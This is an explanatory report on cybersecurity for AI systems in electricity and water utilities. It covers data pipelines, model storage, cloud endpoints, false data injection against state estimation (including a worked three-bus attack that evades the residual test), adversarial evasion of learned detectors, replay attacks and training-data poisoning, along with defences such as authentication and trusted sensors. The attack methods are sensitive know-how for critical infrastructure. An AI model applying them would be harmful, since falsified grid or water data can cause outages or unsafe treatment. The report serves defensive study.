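# Cybersecurity of AI data pipelines, model storage and cloud interfaces in critical utilities

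## How utilities use AI and where its data, models and services sit

Electricity, water and gas utilities use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, find faults, plan maintenance and advise network operators. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which engineers train a model on past data and the model applies the patterns in that data to new readings. Training produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A working system also needs sensors, software that gathers and cleans their readings, and often a cloud service on a supplier's computers. Cyber interference is any deliberate digital act that alters, steals or blocks the data, models or services on which an AI system depends. The harm it can do depends on which of these parts the attacker reaches and how the utility uses the output.

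### From meter to decision

In this hypothetical but typical example, a mid-size electricity distributor delivers power to 300,000 homes and businesses. Its forecasting team has trained a model to predict demand on each part of the network for the next two days, using data from the historian, the database where a utility keeps its time-stamped process measurements. The team keeps every finished version of the model in a model registry, a store that also records what data went into each version. The current version runs in a commercial cloud and receives requests through an endpoint, a network address where a service accepts them. The forecast appears on a screen in the control room.

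At 16:00 on a hot day, a meter in a substation measures 8.4 megawatts flowing into one feeder, a line that supplies a few thousand homes. A remote terminal unit, a small computer in the substation, sends the reading to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which operators use to monitor and control remote equipment. The reading appears on their display a few seconds later, and the historian, a database of past measurements, stores it.

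A copy then leaves the control network through the ingestion pipeline, the chain of software that collects, cleans, aligns and stores data before a model uses it. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, describe the usual steps. The software discards out-of-range values, fills gaps by interpolation, rescales quantities that come in different units and aligns data that arrive at different intervals. SCADA might deliver a value every four seconds, a weather service every five minutes, and a phasor measurement unit (a fast sensor that tracks the voltage wave) 30 values a second. Some steps need an engineer's knowledge, since a zero in a SCADA field may mean the sensor is offline. Preparation can take up to 80% of model development time. Because the pipeline deliberately alters data at every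 step, an additional change is easy to overlook.

The 16:00 reading now has two uses. Within the hour, the pipeline sends it to the endpoint with other recent readings and a weather forecast, and the model returns a predicted peak for the next day. The shift engineer uses this prediction to decide whether a crew may switch off a neighbouring feeder for repairs, which would leave this one carrying both sets of customers. The predicted peak leaves enough spare capacity, so the repair goes ahead. Some months later, the team trains a new version of the model on data that includes the same reading. A single false value would hardly affect the new version, but a steady run of them could skew its forecasts for as long as it stays in service.

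### Control networks, office networks and the Purdue levels

The reading travels as far as the historian through operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The office's information technology (IT) lies beyond the historian. In OT, programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers, handle much of the direct control of pumps, valves, breakers and similar equipment.

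Engineers commonly sort these systems by the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from the physical process at the bottom to the corporate offices at the top. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. The guidance also sets out four principles for operators.

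| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Devices supply data for training predictive models or for spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies on the spot, balance load or help to keep a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens | Models search SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
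| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians | Models predict maintenance needs from historian data and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and software agents streamline office work; other models combine OT and IT data to detect threats |

Predictive models typically sit at levels 0 to 3, according to CISA, and large language models (the kind behind chatbots) at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that staff have exported from the OT network. The distributor's forecaster spans several levels. Its data start at level 0 and collect at level 3, the model runs on a cloud company's computers outside the utility, and its forecast goes to people who work at level 2. CISA encourages utilities to push data out of the OT network so that outside AI systems never need standing access to it. This covers only the outgoing data. The forecast still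 has to come back in, and a control-room decision then depends on a computer that the utility does not own. Some equipment at the lower levels doesn't fit the layering either, because OT suppliers now sell devices with built-in AI that may need an internet connection.

### What utilities do with AI

Stewart and colleagues sort the electricity industry's uses of AI into detection, prediction, optimisation and control, and business and customer work. Some projects belong to more than one group.

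Detection models flag unusual readings that could indicate a failing transformer, a line fault or a network intruder. They can pick up faint patterns that fixed alarm rules miss. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, was building a detector for unusual market prices when it published *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Its staff had traced most such anomalies to incorrect input data in the program that dispatches power plants. Under the existing rule-based checks, some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT describes errors, not attacks, but the figure suggests how long bad data can remain in a large operator's systems.

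ERCOT had two machine-learning forecasting tools in service by August 2025. One predicts how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible users will draw. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. They average the results of several kinds of model, and ERCOT adds a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

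Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, may be the nearest real counterpart to the example distributor. It has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting, according to *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade news from Utility Dive. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, September 2026) reported savings of $20 million from optimising dispatch (the choice of which plants run when) and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting at Santee Cooper and NextEra, a much larger US power company. The companies supplied these figures about their own systems, but the figures still suggest that a corrupted forecast could be expensive well before anyone loses power.

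Optimisation means finding the best settings or plan under constraints. Entergy Louisiana applies AI to smart-meter data to predict which distribution transformers are near failure, so that crews can replace them first. Stewart and colleagues repeat a report that the system had prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes by early 2025, though any such count depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the system. Grid operators also want faster studies of how a new power plant would affect the network. At the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across a band of central US states, these studies took 18 to 27 months in 2025, and the operator hoped that an AI tool from Hitachi would cut the time by up to 80%. Walton (2026) reported in *Machine Learning Curves* on 3 December that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning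 for the same kind of planning. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Department of Energy funding for AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

Utilities use AI in business and customer work for chatbots, outage messages and searches through manuals. Southern California Edison's network engineers ask an internal chatbot, Orca, about devices and fault tickets. By early 2025, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was using generative AI, which composes text, at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, according to Utility Dive.

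Stewart and colleagues cover only electricity, but their groups also fit water. A water company can use AI to forecast demand and schedule its pumps, look for signs of leaks in flow and pressure readings, and adjust chemical dosing to the quality of the incoming water. PLCs run the pumps and valves, operators watch them through SCADA, and a historian stores the readings, so the example would need few changes. The physical dangers differ, because wrong dosing can make people ill, while a disturbance on a power grid can spread across a region within seconds.

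In October 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody can audit, were holding back wider use of AI. One expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such a utility would also struggle to tell after an incident whether someone had interfered with the system.

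### Advice to people and action on equipment

It matters a lot whether a model's output goes to a person or straight to a machine. The distributor's forecast is advisory, so the engineer can compare it with last week's load and disregard it, but a voltage controller that changes its own settings acts directly on equipment. CISA urges caution with such active systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and it advises utilities to limit AI control of OT that has no human in the loop. It also says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

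The distinction between AI that advises staff and AI that controls equipment is not always clear. Stewart and colleagues credit automatic rerouting of power for Entergy's avoided outages, but they also describe the same system as a way to predict failures and send out crews. They also describe wildfire monitoring in California, where a model's high-risk warning can trigger the shutdown of a power line. Anyone assessing such a system has to trace its output through to the switches it can affect.

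Where a model runs depends partly on how quickly it must respond. A controller that must adjust a battery within one second cannot work if its data take five seconds to arrive, so models that control equipment tend to run in the substation or on the device itself. Day-ahead planning can tolerate longer delays, so its models can run in a distant cloud.

Advisory systems can still contribute to physical harm. Suppose false readings lower the distributor's forecast. The engineer approves the repair, the remaining feeder overloads the next afternoon, and its conventional protection disconnects it. This saves the cable but leaves thousands of homes without power, even though no AI system operated a switch. A fallback is the conventional automation or manual procedure that takes over when an AI system is unavailable or distrusted. The distributor's fallback is a spreadsheet based on past load,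 which helps only if someone has a reason to open it.

### Who holds the data and the weights

Stewart and colleagues describe four ways a utility can adopt AI. It can build a model itself, buy a model, buy a tool that contains one or install a device that contains one. The choice largely determines who holds the data and who holds the model weights. Hosting also matters, because a utility can build a model but run it on someone else's computers.

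A utility that builds its own model and runs it on its own machines controls the data, the model and the service. It can inspect the training data, retrain the model and withdraw a bad version. This takes skilled staff, so it suits larger utilities better. The example distributor built its forecaster but rents the endpoint, so the cloud company holds a second copy of the weights. Load readings also pass through that company's systems every hour.

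Some suppliers release a model's weights, so a utility can run the model on its own servers and keep its data on site. Others keep the weights and sell access through an endpoint, so every request sends some of the utility's data off site. Stewart and colleagues call this second arrangement hybrid when the main data store remains on the utility's premises, and they list delay and complicated integration among its drawbacks.

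When a utility buys an AI tool, the supplier usually chooses the model, and the utility may not know which one it is. Avista, a utility in the north-western United States, bought software from Bidgely that identifies the usage behind an unexpectedly high bill. An Avista manager told Utility Dive that the software had cut service calls about such bills by 27% within a year. The software needs customers' usage data, and a Bidgely executive said that utilities had begun to test the company's defences with simulated attacks. CISA advises utilities to ask suppliers where the models in their products run, and to set a data policy on whether suppliers may train models on operational data.

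A device with built-in AI stores the model's weights in the field. In March 2025 the meter maker Itron announced that it would bring NVIDIA processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that equipment at the meter could forecast local load or detect faults without a central computer. Readings can then stay at the meter instead of crossing the network. But the manufacturer often supplies the software updates, and copies of the weights are stored in devices on walls and poles across the service area.

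A system that one utility develops for itself can be a supplier's product for another. Dairyland Power Cooperative, in the US Midwest, developed a private language-model system named VoltWrite and now offers it to other rural cooperatives. Smaller utilities often buy AI systems and seldom have the bargaining power to change a supplier's terms. Large operators face a different restriction. ERCOT, which must comply with the security standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, lists its limited ability to use cloud services among its obstacles to machine learning.

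Most of these projects also combine data. Stewart and colleagues recommend a single store of cleaned data so that all teams work from the same version, and ERCOT, whose records are spread across separate systems, has raised the same idea. A single store should improve accuracy, but CISA warns that centralised operational data can help an attacker design a more targeted attack on the physical process. ERCOT adds that data nobody used to consider sensitive may need better protection once an operating decision depends on them. For example, the distributor's weather feed is public, but a changed temperature in it would change the forecast.

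### What a utility protects first

Security specialists aim to preserve three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read the information. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority, so a meter reading of 8.4 reaches the model as 8.4. Availability means that the information or service is there when someone needs it. CISA treats physical safety separately because OT systems control things that can hurt people, such as a dam or a wastewater plant.

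Utilities usually put integrity, availability and physical safety ahead of confidentiality. Power and water have to flow continuously, so operators can seldom stop the process while they investigate, and a wrong reading or command can damage machinery or injure someone. Offices often put confidentiality first, because nobody can undo a leak of customer records, while most firms can manage for an afternoon without email. A loss of integrity is often harder to notice than a loss of availability. An engineer who receives no forecast knows to fall back on a spreadsheet, but will use a false forecast if it arrives on time and looks reasonable.

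Availability matters more for some tools than for others. Stewart and colleagues, who rate AI uses by the consequences of failure, point out that staff can probably locate a fault by hand if their software is down, whereas losing an outage management system may leave customers without power for longer. Safety can take priority even over supplying electricity. PG&E and other Californian utilities cut power in dry, windy weather to keep their lines from starting fires.

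Confidentiality still matters. CISA says network diagrams, asset inventories and similar engineering records have lasting value to attackers. It also warns that short-lived measurements, such as voltages and flow rates, may persist in a model trained on them. Someone who copied the weights of the distributor's forecasting model could study it at leisure and work out which false readings would cause the largest forecast errors.

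An attacker could interfere with the distributor's forecaster in four places:

| Place of attack | In the example | What an attacker could do | Main property at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Substation meters and the field network | Alter readings so that they give a wrong but plausible picture of the load | Integrity |
| Pipeline | Historian copy, cleaning software, training data | Change data on their way to the model, or teach the next version wrong behaviour | Integrity |
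| Stored model | Weights in the registry | Copy the weights, or replace them with an altered version | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Cloud service | Endpoint, accounts and supplier connections | Block the forecast, read the requests or change the answers | Availability, then the other two |

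## False readings from sensors and field networks

An attacker can falsify a measurement at the sensor, in the remote terminal unit that collects it or on the network link to the control centre. Utilities already check for bad readings because meters fail and lose accuracy. In electricity, the main check is part of state estimation, which calculates one consistent estimate of the network's condition from redundant, noisy measurements. Forecasting models and other AI tools often use the loads and flows from this estimate, so an error that passes the check reaches them as ordinary data. In a false data injection attack, the attacker alters measurements to pass such checks, so that the system computes a wrong but plausible estimate of the physical process.

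### How state estimation finds bad readings

The state of a grid is the voltage at every bus, a point (usually a substation) where lines meet. Each voltage has a size and an angle, which is the timing of its wave relative to a chosen reference bus. Anyone who knows the state can calculate every flow on the network. But most meters report flows and loads rather than angles, and all of them have errors. Grids have more meters than necessary, and the estimator calculates the state that best fits all the readings.

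The simplest version uses the direct-current (DC) approximation, which despite its name describes an ordinary alternating-current (AC) grid. It treats all voltages as equal in size and all angle differences as small, so the power on a line is proportional to the difference in angle between its ends. The readings then follow a linear equation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown angles and e is random meter error. The matrix H describes how the lines connect and how readily each one carries power. The least-squares estimate is the x that makes the squared differences between z and Hx as small as possible, with more weight on the more accurate meters:

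x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix that holds 1/σ² for each meter, where σ is the meter's typical error. The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the difference between the readings and the values calculated from the estimate. To test for bad data, the estimator divides each residual by its σ, squares the result and adds up the squares to get J. If the readings are genuine and their errors follow a normal distribution, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so the operator can choose a threshold that genuine data will exceed only, say, 5% of the time. A second common test examines the largest residual. Both tests can detect a bad reading only if it disagrees with the others.

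### Why a coordinated change passes the test

Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker can avoid any such disagreement. Suppose the attacker adds a list of changes, a, to the readings, and that a = Hc for some list of angle errors c. The estimator now returns

x̂ₐ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix. The new residual is

rₐ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r.

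The residual and J have not changed, so a stricter threshold would not help. The estimated angles are wrong by c, which can be as large as the attacker likes. The false readings are those the meters would have produced if the grid had been in the state x + c.

For example, a grid might have three buses, with a line joining each pair. Bus 1 has a generator and is the reference, with an angle of zero, while buses 2 and 3 supply customers. Every line has a susceptance of 10, so its flow is ten times the angle difference in radians, in units of 100 megawatts. The operator meters only the three line flows. The true angles are −0.06 at bus 2 and −0.08 at bus 3, which give flows of 0.6 from bus 1 to bus 2 (P12), 0.8 from bus 1 to bus 3 (P13) and 0.2 from bus 2 to bus 3 (P23). The loads are therefore 0.4 at bus 2 and 1.0 at bus 3.

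Angle differences around a loop add up to zero, so genuine flows always satisfy P12 − P13 + P23 = 0. With three readings and two unknown angles, this is the only check the operator has. The table leaves out random meter error.

| | True values | Coordinated attack | P12 alone raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P13 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P23 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| P12 − P13 + P23 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
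| Size of residual on each line | 0 | 0 | about 0.067 |
| Estimated load at bus 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Estimated load at bus 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The coordinated attack uses c = (−0.02, 0), so it falsifies only the angle at bus 2. This adds 0.2 to P12 and subtracts 0.2 from P23. The operator sees 80 megawatts at each load instead of the true 40 and 100, and might approve switching work at bus 3 that the real load makes unsafe.

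If the attacker raises P12 alone, the flows no longer add up, and the estimator spreads the mismatch of 0.2 equally over the three lines. With a typical meter error of 0.02, J is about 33, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The operator would know that something was wrong, but the three residuals are equally large, so they don't show which meter is wrong.

Extra meters at the buses would make the coordinated attack harder, because the attacker would have to control many more devices at once. A load meter at bus 2 would still read 0.4 while the line flows implied 0.8. To keep everything consistent, the attacker would have to alter five of the six readings, including the generator's output, which must appear to rise from 1.4 to 1.6. The proof still holds, since H only gains three rows.

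Control rooms generally use the full AC equations, which are nonlinear, and solve them by repeated approximation. The attack also works against this method. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, simulated it on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network that researchers use in place of a real grid. J averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack, although the attack introduced a 4-degree error in one angle. On the 118-bus test system, J stayed at 417, below the alarm threshold of 539.

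### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker in the proof knows H exactly, which requires knowing which lines are in service, their electrical properties and which quantities the utility meters. Some of this changes whenever an operator opens a switch. When Hoque and colleagues varied how much of the 14-bus network the attacker knew, the partly informed attacker was the easiest to detect, easier even than one who knew nothing, because the false readings were large and contradicted one another. An attack designed with the DC approximation also tended to fail against an AC estimator. The AC test missed it only when the attacker knew between half and all of the network's layout.

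The attacker must also change all the necessary meter readings in the same snapshot. In a large grid, this requires access to many substations or to a point in the network where their data come together.

Machine learning has reduced the knowledge an attacker needs. Past readings already obey the physics of the grid, so a model trained on enough of them can learn which combinations are plausible without access to H. Xiao and Weng (2026) tested this in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, using simulated AC networks of 14 to 200 buses. They used 1,440 past snapshots of each network, load patterns from the Pittsburgh utility Duquesne Light and 2% meter noise, and set the residual test to a 5% false-alarm rate. At their standard attack size, 95.1% of the falsified snapshots passed the test, about the same rate as genuine data. A learned detector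 that also relied on residuals let 96.9% through. When they tripled the attack size, the figures fell only to 92.4% and 94.6%.

Xiao and Weng's method still needs data and access to meters. The pass rate fell with fewer snapshots, and on the 14-bus system it dropped sharply when the attacker could alter too few meters. They also point out that utilities now send measurement streams to outside analytics companies. An attacker could therefore use a stolen archive of old readings instead of a stolen network model.

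Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, studied attackers who control only some of the sensors. They simulated a 300-bus grid using a year of real hourly demand data from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. The simulated grid had sensors at 87 buses, and the attacker could see and alter only the compromised ones. When 9 of the 87 were compromised, the errors in estimated load at individual buses added up to 16% of total demand. When all 87 were compromised, they added up to 31%. Most of these errors cancelled out across the grid, so the estimate of total demand was off by an average of only about 15 megawatts in either direction. Islam and colleagues did not simulate how grid operators would have responded, so the physical consequences remain uncertain.

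About 83% of the falsified snapshots passed the chi-squared test, compared with a nominal 95% for genuine data. The difference matters more if the attack has to last. If each hour's result were independent, ten hours of attack would trigger at least one alarm about 84% of the time. But ten hours of genuine data would also do so about 40% of the time, so a single alarm would be weak evidence of an attack.

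### Physical checks beyond the residual

Researchers have proposed several tests to detect attacks that leave the residual small. The results for the three below come only from simulated grids, although some simulations used real demand records.

In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) found that some learned attacks produce readings that fit the physics more closely than genuine readings do. Genuine readings always contain random meter error. A model trained to reproduce past readings learns their predictable part and averages out much of the randomness, so its false readings agree with one another unusually closely. On the 14-bus system, the median J was 40.2 for genuine data and between 1.9 and 10.0 for the attacks. The standard test raises an alarm only when J is too high, so it missed nearly all the attacks.

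The remedy is to raise an alarm when J is too low as well as when it is too high. Liu and colleagues tried this against three published attack methods on the 14-bus and 118-bus AC systems, using load records from ERCOT and 1% meter noise. The two-sided test detected 89% to 99% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 4%, while the standard test detected at most 5%. The two-sided test needs no examples of attacks and adds less than a microsecond to a calculation that takes about 45 milliseconds on the larger system. But if an estimator ran every five minutes, a 4% false-alarm rate would mean about 12 false alarms a day.

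Detection fell to between 70% and 88% when the meter errors were not normally distributed or when errors at different meters were related, as they can be in practice. Detection also depends on how the attacker produces the false readings. Liu and colleagues studied attacks that replace the readings with synthetic ones. An attacker who instead adds Hc to the genuine readings keeps their natural noise and leaves J unchanged, so lowering the threshold does not help detect the attack. Xiao and Weng's method also adds a shift to genuine readings and would probably keep much of the noise. Liu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the new check.

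Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, detect false data from the geometry of the readings. In the three-bus grid, genuine readings hardly ever change in a way that breaks the rule P12 − P13 + P23 = 0. Larger grids have many such rules. The method uses past readings to identify which changes would break these rules, without needing H, and flags new readings in which such changes are too large. Analysts commonly rescale each sensor's readings separately, but this distorts the relations between sensors that the method relies on, so Li and colleagues scale each snapshot as a whole.

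Li and colleagues tested the detection method on four simulated systems of 14 to 118 buses with Duquesne Light load patterns. The attacks shifted the estimated state by more than 5% while the residual stayed close to zero. The method identified the attack period on all four systems. On the larger ones, two other learned detectors kept raising alarms after the attack had ended. The method worked with meter noise of up to about 0.01 per unit, which Li and colleagues consider typical of phasor measurement units. With noise of about 0.08 per unit or more, an attacker could cause a 5% error on the 14-bus system without detection. Missing data also made detection less accurate. With ten meters missing on that system, the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged slightly below 0.71.

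An attack that satisfies a = Hc exactly would break none of the rules, for the same reason that it leaves the residual unchanged. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who must learn the network from noisy records will get it slightly wrong, and needs a more precise estimate than the defender does. This argument is plausible for an outsider but applies less to someone who has stolen the utility's own network model.

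Hoque and colleagues compared two methods for checking an estimated state that had already passed the residual test. A temporal test predicts the next estimate from the recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. A pattern test learns which combinations of angles and voltages occur in normal operation and measures how far the current estimate lies outside them. Six patterns were enough to describe normal behaviour on the 14-bus system, which has 27 state variables. Normal behaviour stayed almost as simple when the load at each bus varied at its own frequency, so they attribute the small number of patterns to the physics of power flow rather than to how they modelled the loads. They simulated attacks that introduced an error gradually at different speeds, with 50 attacks at each speed.

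| Speed of attack | 14-bus: temporal test | 14-bus: pattern test | 118-bus: temporal test | 118-bus: pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 degrees per step | 100% found | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 degrees per step | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02 degrees per step | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |
| False alarms on genuine data | 4.5% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

The temporal test misses slow attacks because its prediction gradually follows the false trend. The pattern test depends on the size of the accumulated error, but on the larger grid it still missed about half of the slowest attacks, so a patient attacker has a reasonable chance of avoiding both. An attacker who falsified readings at several buses together to imitate a normal change in load would also be harder to detect. Hoque and colleagues estimated that an attacker could not easily falsify one chosen angle this way, but they did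 not run the full attack, and their load patterns were synthetic.

### Learned detectors and their weaknesses

Machine-learning detectors can use network traffic as well as physical readings. Hoque and colleagues tested one on traffic recorded from real and virtual substations using IEC 60870-5-104, a protocol that carries SCADA data. The detector read only message headers, which show which devices communicate, how often and with what type of message. It examined 7,107 two-minute periods, of which 637 contained attacks. These results and those from a second set of recordings in the same paper are the only ones among the six 2026 papers here that do not come from simulated grids.

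The detector found 98% of the periods in which an attacker blocked reports and 87% of those with replayed messages. It found only 35% of the periods with messages altered in transit, and 11% of those with simple changes to values. Changing the substation's reading from 8.4 to 6.4 megawatts leaves the headers the same, so a model that uses only headers can't detect the change directly. The detector's false-alarm rate of 2.4% means about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift, and Hoque and colleagues warn that staff might start to ignore them.

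The second set of recordings paired network traffic with physical measurements and covered normal operation and five kinds of attack. The detector's score depended heavily on how the researchers divided the data. When they shuffled the half-second periods before splitting them into training and test sets, its average F1 score was 0.96. When they trained it on earlier periods and tested it on later ones, the average was 0.88, and on the final quarter of the data it was 0.80. Shuffling puts near-copies of the test data into the training set, whereas a utility always runs a detector on data recorded after the training data. All five types of model scored between 0.05 and 0.12 lower when tested on later periods, and the four strongest types differed by only 0.03 in that test. A utility buying a detector may therefore learn more by asking how the supplier tested it than what kind of model it uses.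 Even the lower scores may be too high, since each kind of attack came from a separate recording session and the models may have learned to recognise the session.

Attackers can also design false readings to fool a particular detector. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, simulated DC systems of 14 to 300 buses and attacked a neural network that had been highly accurate on ordinary false data. It detected only 30% to 40% of the specially designed attacks. Adversarial training, in which the detector also learns from such attacks, raised this to 59% to 64%. With the researchers' own defence, the detector caught 92% to 96%. This defence adds randomly chosen extra values to each input, so the attacker can't predict exactly what the detector will receive.

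Both defences lengthened training from 10 to 35 seconds. The random values tripled the size of the network but added only 0.1 milliseconds to each decision. The attacker in these tests knew the model and its training data but not about the extra values. Padding the input with zeros worked almost as well, at 93% to 95%. The main argument for random values is therefore that an informed attacker could work around the zeros, but Riya and colleagues left attacks that adapt to the defence for later work.

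Hoque and colleagues restricted their attacker to readings that the grid could physically produce, and the detector still did badly. On the simulated 14-bus system, where the attacker could exploit unmetered lines, the detector found only 26% of the attacks. Training it on similar attacks raised this to 53% but slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary data.

The 300-bus simulation by Islam and colleagues gives a less favourable picture of learned detectors, even though they trained all ten on examples of the new attack. The detectors missed an average of 84% of the falsified snapshots, with a false alarm rate of 5.4% against a target of 5%. Adding physical consistency checks to the detectors helped a great deal against cruder attacks, and for one older method it cut the share that escaped a graph-based detector from 90% to 12%. The best detector overall missed about 11% of attacks across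 all eight methods, but 74% of those using the new one.

### Wrong clocks, old readings and water treatment

Phasor measurement units need a shared clock to compare voltage angles at different places, and most get the time from satellite signals. At 60 hertz, a clock error of 53 microseconds shifts an angle by 0.02 radians, the same as the false angle in the three-bus example. An attacker who interferes with the time signal doesn't have to alter the measurement, because the unit measures the voltage correctly but attaches the wrong time to it. Utilities can compare the satellite time with a stable local clock or a time signal sent by cable, but this requires extra equipment at each station.

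In a replay attack, an attacker records genuine readings and sends them again later to hide what is happening. A complete set of readings from an earlier moment is physically consistent and contains natural noise, so it would normally pass both the standard residual test and the two-sided version. Replaying only some of the readings is riskier for the attacker because the old values may contradict the live ones.

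Water companies face the same problem. Suppose a storage tank has a floor area of 500 square metres, and pumps add water 0.2 cubic metres a second faster than customers use it. After ten minutes, the level should have risen by 24 centimetres. If an attacker replays an earlier, steady reading, the PLC may keep the pumps running until the tank overflows. Flow meters on the inlet and outlet would reveal the false reading, because the difference between inflow and outflow must match the change in volume. The attacker would then have to falsify the flows too, just as the grid attacker had to alter the bus meters.

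Chemical treatment is harder to check this way. If a false reading shows too little chlorine, the control system may add more, and the plant's other sensors may not react quickly. A second analyser on a separate connection can check the reading, as can laboratory samples, though samples taken every few hours may come too late.

### Securing the readings and changing the network

Authentication lets the control centre verify that a reading came from the right device and that nobody changed it on the way. The device and the control centre share a secret key. For each message, the device uses the key to calculate a short code from the reading, the time and a counter. The control centre repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Without the key, an attacker on the network cannot produce a valid code for a changed value, and the counter lets the control centre detect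 old messages that are sent again. The standard IEC 62351 sets out authentication methods for the main grid protocols. Authentication is a much more direct defence than a better detector against the attacks on message contents that the header-based detector mostly missed.

Message authentication protects a reading only after the device has calculated the authentication code. If an attacker has taken over the remote terminal unit, tampered with the sensor's wiring or interfered with its clock, the control centre will receive a false reading with a valid code. Most of the cost comes from equipping and maintaining field devices. Many older devices cannot calculate the code, so the utility has to replace them or put an extra device in front of them. Staff also need to issue and renew keys for thousands of devices, and a mistake can block genuine readings when operators need them.

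A utility that cannot protect every sensor can choose a few as trusted references and protect them with authentication, locked enclosures and a separate communication link. It needs enough of them to determine the whole state by themselves. A hidden attack adds Hc to the readings, where H is the matrix relating the state to the readings and c is the error introduced into the state estimate. The attack avoids the trusted sensors only if Hc is zero for each of them. Because those sensors determine the whole state, this is possible only when c is zero, so no hidden attack remains.

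In the three-bus grid, one trusted meter on the generator is not enough. An attacker could keep the total at 1.4 and use false flows of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2 to make the two loads appear to swap places. A second trusted meter, on either load, would prevent this. A large grid would need many trusted meters. Islam and colleagues calculated that at least 87 buses in their 300-bus grid needed sensors for every bus to have one or be next to one. Securing 87 sites would be expensive, but securing fewer would still limit which loads an attacker can falsify.

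An operator can also use a moving-target defence, making small, deliberate changes to the network so that the attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Li and colleagues use the same three-bus grid to show how changing one line alters the rule the flows must obey. If the reactance of the line between buses 1 and 2 falls by half, the rule becomes 0.5 × P12 − P13 + P23 = 0. With the same loads, the true values of P12, P13 and P23 are now 0.72, 0.68 and 0.32. An attacker who still adds 0.2 to P12 and takes 0.2 from P23 leaves a mismatch of 0.1. With a meter error of 0.02, J is about 11, enough to trigger the alarm.

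Halving a line's reactance is a much larger change than most operators would make, and smaller changes leave smaller mismatches. The utility needs equipment that can adjust the lines, and the new flows may cost more than the ones it would otherwise choose. It must also update its estimator and any detector trained on the old pattern. An attacker who can still read the measurements could eventually learn the new rule, so the operator would have to make changes faster than the attacker could collect enough data. Xiao and Weng found that attacks were less effective with fewer snapshots, which suggests that this could work, but they did not test it on a network that kept changing.

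## Tampering with incoming and training data

Authentication can show that a power reading was unchanged when it left the substation. But an attacker can still alter it without touching a meter by getting into the ingestion pipeline, where software converts readings, fills gaps and aligns the data. Altering the inputs to a trained forecasting model misleads it only while the alteration lasts. If the attacker poisons the training data instead, the next version of the model learns wrong behaviour and keeps it until someone retrains it on clean records.

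### Who can write to the pipeline

The example distributor's pipeline has seven steps, and different people and programs can write to the data at each one.

| Step | Who can write to the data | What a wrong value does later |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Field devices, accounts that copy data out of the historian, outside suppliers such as a weather service | Enters the next forecast and the archive |
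| Message queue, which holds readings until the pipeline can process them | Any program with a sender's password | A forged, repeated or withheld message leaves a false value or a gap |
| Cleaning | Data engineers and the accounts that run their scripts | A changed limit or conversion factor alters genuine readings too |
| Time alignment | Anyone who controls the clock and time-zone settings | A one-hour shift pairs each load with the wrong temperature |
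| Labelling | Staff, contractors, software that reads the fault log | A fault marked as normal teaches a detector to ignore similar faults |
| Storage | Database administrators, backup systems, cloud storage accounts | An old record changes after it has passed every check |
| Retraining | Engineers and the scheduled job that selects the data | Errors in the selected data become part of the new weights |

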